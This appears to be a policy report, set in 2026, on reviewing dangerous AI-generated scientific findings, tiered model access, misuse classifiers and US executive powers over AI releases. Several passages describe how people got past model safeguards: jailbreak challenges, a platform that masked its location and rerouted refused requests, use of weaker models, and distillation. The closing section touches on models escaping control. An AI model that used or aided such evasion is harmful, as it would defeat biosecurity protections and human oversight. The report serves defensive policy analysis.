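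The model will still produce surprises, so a program should flag its results by subject. The list of subjects has to be broad. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that on 26 October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. A filter limited to papers about encryption might have missed this result, even though modern cryptography depends on some problems being slow to solve. Nothing public suggests that the result weakens any cryptographic code in use.

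Suppose that a company has 722 manuscripts in the life sciences and that seven of them are really sensitive. A filter that catches 90% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce:

- 7 × 0.90 + 715 × 0.05 ≈ 42 flagged manuscripts

At two days each, four specialists could read the flagged manuscripts in about a month. The filter would probably miss one of the seven, so the specialists should also read a random sample of the unflagged manuscripts.

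The reviewer must know the field well enough to judge whether the finding is correct and what it would let someone do that they could not do before. Researchers waiting for credit should not review their own work. Outside reviewers can help if they agree to confidentiality. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared separate results on lattice cryptography, one of the newer kinds of cryptography, with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them.

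If the reviewer is still worried, the company should take the finding to the same cleared government contact who handles worrying test results. A reviewer who suspects that a document contains restricted data should stop and phone the contact, because emailing the document could spread the data. For anything else, the contact should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the company decides for itself whether to publish. Without a deadline, a slow official could block publication indefinitely despite having no legal power to do so.

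The company then has four choices:

- It can publish in full if the finding adds little to what an attacker could already learn. Nearly all findings will fall into this group.
- It can delay if defenders can use the time. The cryptography case fits well, because newer standards without the same weaknesses already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.
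- It can publish in part if the conclusion is useful without the method. It should first arrange a lawful way to give the rest to people who need it, which officials lacked in the H5N1 case.
- It can withhold the finding if publication would remove a real obstacle and no defence is likely soon.

Publishing only part of a discovery can confuse people. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not name the systems. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, called the matter "a big deal" and said he could not give all the details yet. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that, a day after the announcement, experts were urging calm and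 pointing out that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The warning was still useful because everyone could act on the advice to upgrade. Most people could do nothing about a vague warning of a new way to make a pathogen, and an attacker might learn from it where to look.

Withholding a discovery works only until someone else makes it. If five rivals each had a 10% chance a month of finding it, the chance that none would find it within six months is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. These odds are invented, but two companies did separately find cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument against permanent secrecy in a busy field, but a weaker one against a short delay that defenders can use. A company should reconsider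 each withheld finding every few months, and sooner if a rival releases a comparable model.

### Hidden errors and commercial motives

Mathematicians have corrected OpenAI's published manuscripts because they could read them. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI has also announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but has kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They first want to be convinced that it is correct. That is a reasonable way to avoid an embarrassing mistake, but few others can check the claim or build on it until the physicists finish.

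The same secrecy can serve a company's commercial interests. OpenAI is planning a stock market listing, and Information Age suggested that impressive mathematics could help its valuation. A company could announce a discovery, benefit from the publicity and keep the evidence private on grounds of safety. It could also keep a valuable finding from competitors by labelling it dangerous. An independent panel that advises OpenAI has urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid using breakthroughs as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This is sound advice for mathematics, but for a dangerous finding in biology the prompts might be the most sensitive part, because they would let someone with a similar model repeat the work.

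Some rules would make false claims of danger less attractive. When a company withholds a finding, it could deposit a dated copy with an outside body that has secure storage, much as the *Physical Review* kept the plutonium papers. While the finding is secret, the company could agree not to sell products based on it, except to people building a defence. It could also publish how many findings it withholds each year in each field, and let an outside reviewer examine a few of them. A company that gave up credit and revenue would have little reason to exaggerate the danger.

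Even an honest review delays some papers. In the example above, about 94% of the manuscripts would go out without delay, but a subject filter would flag a large share of the papers on viruses and hardly any on plant growth. It would therefore slow researchers working on vaccines and treatments the most. The company should hire enough virologists to read those papers first.

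## Choosing who gets access and watching for misuse

A company that has reviewed its model's discoveries still has to decide who outside the company may use the model. If it hosts the model itself, it has five main choices, from widest to narrowest:

- release to the public with classifiers
- release to the public with some scientific subjects blocked
- trusted access for vetted users
- access for governments and chosen partners only
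- no release

A company can combine these. OpenAI, for example, sells GPT-6 Astra to the public and gives approved biologists a version that refuses less.

### Public release with classifiers

A classifier scores each request or answer for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks anything that scores above a cutoff the company chooses. A lower cutoff stops more attackers but also more harmless customers. To build its classifiers, Anthropic wrote out which kinds of content to allow and forbid, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. Some systems save money by running a cheap check on every conversation and a more careful one only on the conversations it flags.

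In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past an early version of a safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one by using a single method for all eight. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version wrongly refused about one harmless request in 2,000 and added about 1% to computing costs.

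UK AISI, which has no product to sell, reported less favourable findings. In December 2025 it said that it had found a way through the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the expert time needed to get past the biological safeguards had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Requiring seven hours of expert work would stop most casual misuse but not a state programme, and someone who finds a way through can share it.

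A safeguard can also fail because it does not cover the subject at all. Google evaluates coverage and resistance to attack separately in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. An executive should ask for both results, because a classifier that resists attack can still miss a danger it was never trained to recognise.

A dangerous project can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends that organisations using scientific AI agents monitor the whole plan as it develops, including the tools the agent uses and any extra access it requests.

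### What false alarms cost

Biology classifiers have the same problem with false alarms as Anthropic's nuclear one. Suppose that customers have 1,000,000 conversations with a model and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

- Malicious conversations caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

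The classifier finds 9 or 10 of the 10 malicious conversations, but only about one flag in 530 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about five months of full-time work to review them all. The reviewer also has to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous question, and might miss one after reading several hundred harmless conversations in a row.

The company could skip the review and block every flagged conversation automatically. That would be quick, but it would also interrupt 5,000 harmless conversations, and nobody would find out who was behind the malicious ones.

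Biologists would be interrupted far more often than other customers. Suppose that 1,000 of the customers study dangerous pathogens and have ten conversations each, and that their conversations trigger half of the false alarms. The system would wrongly flag a quarter of their conversations (2,500 of 10,000) and about one in 400 of everyone else's.

One remedy is to count flags by account and investigate only customers with at least three flags in ten conversations. If flags fell at random, this would clear nearly all ordinary customers, but about 47% of the pathogen researchers would still reach three flags, leaving some 470 legitimate scientists to investigate. A better cutoff would not help much, because these scientists do discuss the subjects that the classifier is meant to flag. The company needs to know who its customers are to tell these scientists apart from an attacker.

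Homeland Security News Wire warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would push research into less accountable channels.

### A public version with some subjects blocked

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. It also released Claude Mythos 5, but not to the general public. A US export order briefly interrupted access to both models.

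Anthropic cited biology as a reason for Fable 5's limits. It said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could no longer say the same of its newest models. The older safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so the company extended them to cover work that only a trained biologist would attempt.

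Blocking an entire subject protects against skilled people whose questions look innocent, because the system does not have to judge intent. But it also denies those answers to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. A company can reduce this problem by offering a weaker model instead of refusing outright. OpenAI did this for hacking-related prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but customers could easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

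This approach fails if the weaker model is still capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic found that someone had used Opus 5, another of its public models, to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A company should therefore set limits for all its models together, and review its older models whenever it tightens the rules on a new one.

### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

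OpenAI initially limited GPT-Rosalind to qualified business customers in the United States, citing concerns about biological misuse. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) required customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance and safety oversight, and keep the model in a secure environment open only to approved users. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In June OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) offered a managed workspace to those without an enterprise account.

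Before granting access, OpenAI reviews an applicant's mission, intended use and ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies can apply separately for approved work such as biodefence and public health. Customers must guard against misuse by their own staff. According to Infobae, a qualified person must also review GPT-Rosalind-6's results before anyone uses them in experiments, publications or other important decisions.

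In return, scientists get a model that refuses much less. OpenAI trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company does not use automated monitors to block that version's answers in real time. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting, but it also looks for misuse afterwards and can restrict or withdraw access.

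On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the public GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6, which are for vetted customers, refused 1.8% and 9.4% respectively. The increase between the two Rosalind models suggests that OpenAI became more cautious even with these customers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. The lower level, Discovery, covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. The higher level, Research, requires a further review and includes the newest model. In OpenAI's tests, the newest model succeeded at 37.7% of genomics tasks on the first attempt, compared with 16.7% for the older one, so a laboratory approved only for Discovery has a much weaker model for genomics. It might make up some of the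 difference by using GPT-6 Astra for questions that Astra will answer.

Vetting burdens small and foreign laboratories the most. A laboratory at an American university can apply through a special academic plan, but one elsewhere has to go through an institution with a business agreement. A scientist with no institution has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI could make the system fairer by publishing how many applications it rejects and why, answering within a fixed time, and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

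Trusted access can fail because of one person inside a respectable organisation. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked at an institution that would pass almost any vetting, and under a trusted-access scheme he would have faced fewer automatic barriers than a member of the public.

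A company knows what its vetted customers are supposed to be doing, so if a cancer laboratory starts asking how bird flu spreads, that is a much stronger sign of possible misuse than the same questions from an anonymous account. OpenAI monitors for use that does not fit a customer's approved purpose. It should also keep blocking in real time the few requests that no approved project could need, because this would almost never hinder legitimate scientists.

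### Governments and partners only

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, initially releasing it only to vetted cybersecurity experts and giving the US government early access. Its stated concern was misuse by hackers, not biological risk, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that the first users would come through Google's Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders, and that Google would use their feedback to strengthen safeguards before expanding access. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would be next, but Google had set no date for a general launch.

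Google designed Argon to refuse to help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Those refusals matter even for the first users, because Google has vetted them to defend computer networks, not to handle dangerous biology. Before opening Argon to more people, Google should check the model's biological safeguards separately, since it will learn little about them from the feedback of hackers and network engineers.

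OpenAI has taken a similar approach in biology. On 29 May 2026, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reported that OpenAI pays for their access. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Two others, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, use the model for DNA screening. Screening is a good place to start because a supplier can update its screening software much faster than anyone can develop a vaccine.

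Restricting a model to governments and partners protects against misuse by nearly everyone else, but it also excludes nearly all civilian research. It gives a few organisations a commercial and scientific lead, and gives officials early use of a tool they might want for weapons. The restriction fails if a partner leaks its access or if the partners do nothing useful with the model. The company should therefore agree with each partner on what that partner will build and by when, and reconsider the arrangement if the work does not happen.

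### No release

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its general safety standards, without singling out biology. Withholding a model from release prevents customers from misusing it, but employees still can, and thieves can still steal it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools.

Withholding a model is the right choice when a company does not yet know what the model can do, or when a capability would help attackers much more than defenders. It also gives up the most, because patients get nothing from an unreleased model that could have helped to find a drug, and its developer earns nothing from it. The protection ends when a rival releases something similar.

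### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Monitoring helps a company find people its access rules were supposed to keep out. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever. The applicants proposed to alter the virus in ways that would affect how easily it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic worried about the combination, and also noted that the virus occurs naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

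Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Its developers had also built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and the other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research documents, which emphasised the functions the virus would lose rather than those it would gain.

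In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on experiments about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all the work with its weakest ones. The company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. This is good evidence that the classifiers reduced the help the researcher received, although Anthropic is judging its own safeguards.

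The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. One was the poxvirus grant application, on how those viruses disable immune defences. The researchers wanted to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Another researcher catalogued venom molecules, including some that paralyse, in search of painkillers and other medicines. A third researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of the venom and toxin research through as intended.

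In all five cases, the science could have served either a medical or a military purpose. Even a truthful answer from the researcher might not have shown which. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Signs of secrecy were ambiguous too. Scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they want it for. Scientists who write vague progress reports might be concealing a weapon or protecting an unpublished result. Anthropic could read some of the conversations but could not visit the laboratories or question the people who paid for the work.

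Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers under its rule about unsupported countries, which did not require it to judge their intent. That rule would not have helped if an American laboratory had asked the same questions. Anthropic would then have needed to know who the scientists were, who funded them and what they had said they would do, which is the information that trusted access collects.

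Investigators also need records. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some customer data, but drug companies often want suppliers to keep none because their unpublished research is valuable. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to keep only flagged conversations, delete them after a fixed period unless an investigation is open, and log every employee who reads one. A customer that rejects those terms can still use the model for everything except advanced biology.

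### How much time withholding buys

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind in general ability, within the historical range of three to seven months. If the same lag applies to biology, a company that withheld a new capability in mid-November 2026 would keep it from attackers who rely on open models until about mid-March 2027. That is roughly seven months before the new US policy on DNA screening takes full effect.

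The lag in biology could well be longer. Measures of general ability depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where training data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. Data on why laboratory experiments fail is much scarcer, and an open-weight developer may have little of it.

But the lag could also be shorter, or even negative. Many biological design tools are open from the day they come out, so they have no lag. GPT-6 Astra refused more than a quarter of the questions on OpenAI's biological-risk test, so an older open model with its refusals removed might be more useful to an attacker than a better model that still refuses.

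Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also complicates the estimate. Anthropic reports that between February and its September report, seven laboratories in China used fake accounts and other deception to distill Claude on a large scale. It also found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled model. Anthropic has seen no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Withholding a model may lengthen the lag because rivals have no answers to copy.

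Withholding one model delays attackers by a few months. If companies withheld every new model until open ones caught up, attackers would stay about four months behind indefinitely, and defenders would get a head start with each model. Companies should therefore decide in advance which screening firms and health agencies will get each model first.

### The case for open weights

There are strong arguments for open models, especially for the many tools that pose little danger. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' data never leaves the building. A laboratory in a country that American companies do not serve can use one without breaking any rules. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Openness also lets outsiders study how safeguards fail, and it prevents a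 few companies from deciding who may do advanced biology.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights openly is that nobody can withdraw them if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Advocates of openness answer that a release adds little danger if similar models are already available. That is often true of a single release, but the small increases in danger from many releases can add up.

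Classifiers offer little protection once users control the software, so developers of open-weight models have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models from the start. They filter the training data to remove documents on sensitive subjects. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and other institutions trained fairly small models this way. The models kept their other abilities, and they still performed poorly on dangerous biology after extra training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, far more than it usually takes to undo refusal training.

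Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a web search supplied it. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering may be easier to undo in specialised tools. In 2025 another team gave Evo 2 extra training on the kind of viral data that its developers had left out, and recovered some of the missing ability, though the model's performance was still weak.

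Filtering also poorly suits a company that wants to sell advanced biology capabilities to vetted scientists, because it removes the knowledge they are paying for. The company would have to train separate filtered and unfiltered models, whereas OpenAI uses the same parameters for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6.

A developer should therefore test an open-weight model after removing its refusals and giving it the extra training that a capable attacker could afford. If the modified model would be too dangerous to offer the public as a hosted model, the developer should not publish the weights. It could still publish a smaller or filtered version and give vetted scientists access to the full model.

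Controls on training data would make it harder to restore dangerous knowledge to a model that had been filtered to exclude it. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter limits on sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Such limits would have to give vaccine researchers quick access to the data, since they need much of it for the same reasons an attacker would.

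## Using executive powers without a new law

A company normally decides who may use its models, but on 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its newest models. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and the Commerce Department relied on export rules. The president has several other powers that might apply to AI models. Congress granted most of them with factories, weapons or foreign trade in mind, so it is often unclear what they allow.

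### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a much milder, voluntary process. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A further clause rules out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

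The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests, so a developer cannot look up the threshold.

An early draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory, and a later one set the review at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the 30-day period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. Thirty days is long enough for question sets and agent tasks but too short for a trial like Active Site's, which needed eight weeks in the laboratory.

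The tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order does not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology, chemistry or physics, such as a biological design tool that cannot hack. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra would probably qualify because of its hacking ability, and the order does not stop officials from also examining its biological capabilities while they have access to it.

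Earlier policy was broader. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden directed the Energy Department to evaluate how frontier models could affect nuclear and radiological weapons. It also gave several agencies 210 days to plan evaluations for chemical and biological threats, according to a list of tasks in The Decoder. Trump rescinded that policy by memorandum in the same week as the order, New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reported. CAISI and NNSA can still test for these dangers, but only under separate voluntary arrangements.

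No later order appears to have widened the threshold. Officials finalised the review framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October which models the framework covered.

The president could close the gap with a short amendment that adds a threshold for each scientific field. NSA would be the wrong agency to set those thresholds, since its expertise is in codes and computer networks. NNSA could set them for nuclear weapons, and the health and defence departments have biologists and chemists with security clearances.

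An amendment could also address a criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, check the assessments. It also recommends published criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. In biology, those criteria would help determine which vaccine laboratories get a new model first, so keeping them secret would be hard to justify.

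### The letter to Anthropic

The export case began with a report about hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that a researcher at Amazon had found an apparent way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item.

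From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restrictions and set no end date, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Anthropic could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign persons, so late on the same day it disabled both models for everyone.

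Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that recalling every model with a narrow potential weakness of this kind would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the administration had not yet publicly explained its reasons. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) noted that a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work considered it defensive research. A report from a single source suggested that officials were also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with the company.

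On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, exempting Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted its limits on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The licence requirement had lasted 18 days. Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, reported that Anthropic had added safeguards by then and that Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations in early July.

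### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the law, agencies identify those technologies through a process that includes public comment, but there was no public comment before the letter. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

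The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also disputed whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Canada uses a hosted model, the parameters typically stay on a server in the United States and only the answers cross the border. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no controlled code or technology. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now. The rules also define technology as information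 needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed.

The government can argue that an adversary mostly wants a model's help, which a remote user can get without ever possessing the parameters. Export rules have long covered intangible things such as software and technical data, and explaining controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. A model's answer that contains controlled details about producing a dangerous pathogen might also qualify. It is a much bigger step to treat all access to a general-purpose model as an export because a few of its possible answers would qualify.

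One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Because the department withdrew the restrictions quickly, the court may never decide what counts as an export.

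### The same tool and a biology model

The Commerce Department could send a similar letter about a biology model, and in some ways its legal position would be stronger. Section 744.4 of the regulations covers items that might contribute to chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, so the department would not need to rely on the rule about military intelligence. Neighbouring sections cover nuclear weapons and missiles. Section 744.6 restricts what Americans may do to support such weapons, including by providing services, so officials might not have to argue that access to a model is an export. But these rules depend on a link to weapons work, which can be hard to establish, as Anthropic's five biology cases show.

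Suppose outside testers find that a hosted model can solve a laboratory problem that has held up a foreign weapons programme. Officials could name the model in a letter and require a licence for foreign users the same day. The company could then apply for licences for particular laboratories, or ask for a list of exempt organisations like the one Lutnick approved for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, many drug companies and universities would lose access for part of their research teams, because foreign scientists make up a large share of the staff in American biology laboratories. If the model also wrote software and answered legal questions, a letter covering all its uses would interrupt much work unrelated to biology.

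A licence rule for foreigners would also not restrict dangerous Americans. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a US government scientist, and he would have kept his access under such a rule. In the Anthropic case, Americans lost access only because the company could not separate them from foreign users.

A letter would also do little about open-weight models, which include most biological design tools, because the export regulations generally don't cover published software and information. It would mainly affect companies that still control their models and could have restricted access themselves.

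### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. The government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI told officials who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities.

Officials approved a broad launch after more tests and meetings, according to an Axios report cited by Cyprus Mail. OpenAI released the model in early July, about two weeks after the preview. It had advertised improvements in biology, coding and cyber security, but linked the delay only to the cyber framework.

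No public order required OpenAI to wait. It could probably have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. An informal request can be a good way to gain time, because the two sides can adjust it daily and the company keeps the model running for people who need it. But a laboratory excluded from the first group would find it hard to sue over a decision that OpenAI had formally made itself, and the public has no record of what the tests found.

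### Other powers available to the president

Besides an export letter, officials could use other tools on a worrying scientific model. These are generally slower or narrower, though some have a stronger legal basis.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Reach over unreleased models | Legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Risk that an item reaches a dangerous foreign user | Hours | Covers foreign staff and partners | High for remote access |
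| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Days for a priority order, months for a reporting system | Strong for information, weak for stopping a release | Moderate for reports, high for forced changes to a model |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Days | Only where a foreign interest is involved | High |
| Procurement | A government purchase | Months for new terms, days to cancel | Whatever the contract provides | Low for contract terms, high for punishment |
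| Research partnership | Agreement by both sides | Months | Strong for partners, none for others | Low |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used the information-collecting power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and red-teaming results, including tests of whether the models could help someone make biological weapons. Such reports are probably the best way for officials to learn of a capability that only the model's developer has seen. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this use of the Act.

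Using the Act to block a release would be much more doubtful, because Congress designed it to get things made. Officials could also use it to override a company's safety limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's restrictions on military use. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so officials should check that the power they want to use is still in force.

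The president's main emergency economic power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Reddie mentions as possibly relevant to AI. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, he can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use this power within days to stop a named foreign weapons institute from buying access to a model. He would have little basis for using it on an American company's private research if no foreigner were involved.

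Courts have also limited how presidents can use this Act. Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges may be sceptical of other new uses.

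Procurement gives the government influence over companies that want to sell to it. A contract could require a company to test its models for biological and chemical risks, report worrying results within days, and let officials examine models before release. Trump's June memorandum gave national security agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. An agency that can switch suppliers can more credibly insist on safety terms like these.

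But a company can turn down the contract. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion by June 2026. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic was more powerful because it barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's lawsuit over the label was still unresolved in June. A court is much more likely to accept a safety requirement in a contract than a label that looks like punishment for disagreeing with officials.

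The Genesis Mission, the programme behind NNSA's Aires Tide test vehicle, shows how a research partnership might work. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The programme's priority fields include biotechnology and nuclear energy, so government scientists may use partners' models on some of the subjects that Executive Order 14409 omits. If a partner let them try an unreleased model, they might notice a dangerous ability months before the model's public release.

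However, the programme is meant to speed up research, and a laboratory director who needs a model to meet a deadline has a reason to play down a worrying result. Staff who do not depend on the project should therefore be responsible for safety testing. The agreement should also specify who must report a dangerous finding and to whom. Trump's June memorandum calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI, according to CADE Project's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. If companies could use these facilities, they could examine such a finding more safely with cleared officials.

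### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

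The White House accord also deals more with models escaping control than with people misusing them. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether models behave as their designers intended, and to try to prevent models from hacking into systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An auditor who looked only for departures from the designers' intentions could miss a model that helped a customer design a pathogen but otherwise behaved as intended.

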